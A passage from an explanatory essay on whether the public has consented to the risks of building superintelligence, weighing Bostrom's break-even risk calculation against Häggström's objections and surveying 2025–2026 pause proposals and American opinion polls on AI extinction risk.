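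Häggström also doubts that Bostrom is measuring what people want. Many people care about what happens after they die, and he thinks the average person would find a 20% chance of dying in 2030 an absurd trade for a chance of living to 1,000. It would be paternalistic to press that trade on them because a calculation shows they would gain. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, since the young also want their parents to live.

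Bostrom could reply that he is working out what is in people's interests, which is useful whoever makes the decision. A doctor has to estimate the odds before a patient can consent. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means that the surgery comparison can only inform the patient's decision and can't justify going ahead.

If a majority of healthy people vote to pause AI development for 20 years, many old and sick people who would gladly have taken the risk will die. They have a real complaint, which defenders of a pause tend to overlook. But a dying patient's right to gamble has limits. Most people would let such a patient take an experimental drug with a 30% chance of killing them. They would not let the patient release it into the hospital's ventilation if it had a 30% chance of killing everyone on the ward, even if it might also cure them.

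People on the ward would also differ in how much they could gain. The table applies Bostrom's formula to individuals, using invented life expectancies.

| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Years left if it succeeds | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80, treatment adds 20 years | 8 | 28 | 71% |
| Aged 10, treatment adds 20 years | 70 | 90 | 22% |
| Aged 10, treatment prevents ageing | 70 | 1,400 | 95% |
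| Any age, never receives the treatment | 40 | 40 | 0% |

At a risk of 50%, the 80-year-old in the first row gains from a launch and the child in the second row loses. Bostrom recognises such conflicts. He says people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore shorten the wait.

This holds only if the worst-off receive the treatment. Anyone left out bears the risk and gains nothing in return. A treatment for ageing could raise the same problem as the bird-flu vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country and the people who build the system may gain more than others, but he leaves this issue outside the scope of his paper. To address this complaint, a developer could make a legally enforceable promise in advance to provide the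 treatments to everyone. That would make the exchange fairer, but it wouldn't be the same as asking for consent.

### What would count as public consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The second condition makes public agreement necessary even if scientists are satisfied, much as a patient can refuse an operation that every doctor recommends. But the statement doesn't specify how strong the buy-in must be or which public has to give it.

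*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a possible treaty for such a ban, which could postpone superintelligence for decades. It acknowledges that this would mean giving up useful AI and would create some risk of authoritarian control, though it considers that risk smaller than the one the world faces now.

The proposals of 2026 are milder. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and would let the government block dangerous training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such laws would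 let elected officials refuse, and a government's approval means little if it can't refuse. But the laws wouldn't require anyone to ask the public, and a 60-day wait is too short for an election campaign.

For now, the best evidence of what the public would say comes from polls, nearly all of them American. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults that accompanied the October statement. Fortune (2025) reported that 5% supported the current unregulated development of advanced AI, while 64% thought superintelligence should wait until it is provably safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it once someone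 had confirmed it was safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show this, because people who didn't endorse the status quo may have had no opinion. The institute was also campaigning for the ban when it published the poll.

Other polls show a public that is worried but divided about what to do. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported on a poll for Politico, also in September. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在*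 (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency, gives more of the results:

- 78% saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought this almost certain.
- 48% favoured a pause in developing more advanced systems, and 31% wanted development to continue.
- 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in order to make AI safer, and 37% would take the risk in order to lead.

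The last question comes closest to asking about consent, because it makes people choose between safety and something they want. The answers amount to neither permission for the companies nor a clear refusal.

People may also have given their answers little thought. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. That is about half the share who had told YouGov that AI would probably destroy humanity. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may feel they can do nothing about it, and others may not have meant their answer literally. Politicians could easily mistake either group for people who accept the risk.

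Pollsters don't seem to have asked what probability of extinction people would accept, or for what benefits. A useful poll would state the odds and the benefits together, such as a 5% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance of a cure for most cancers within ten years, and would also offer a slower, safer option. The wording would matter, since Schubert and colleagues found that people judge extinction very differently when reminded of the future it would prevent. The poll would also have to reach far beyond the United States. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even if all of them agreed, developers would still be far short of the majority that Häggström asks for.
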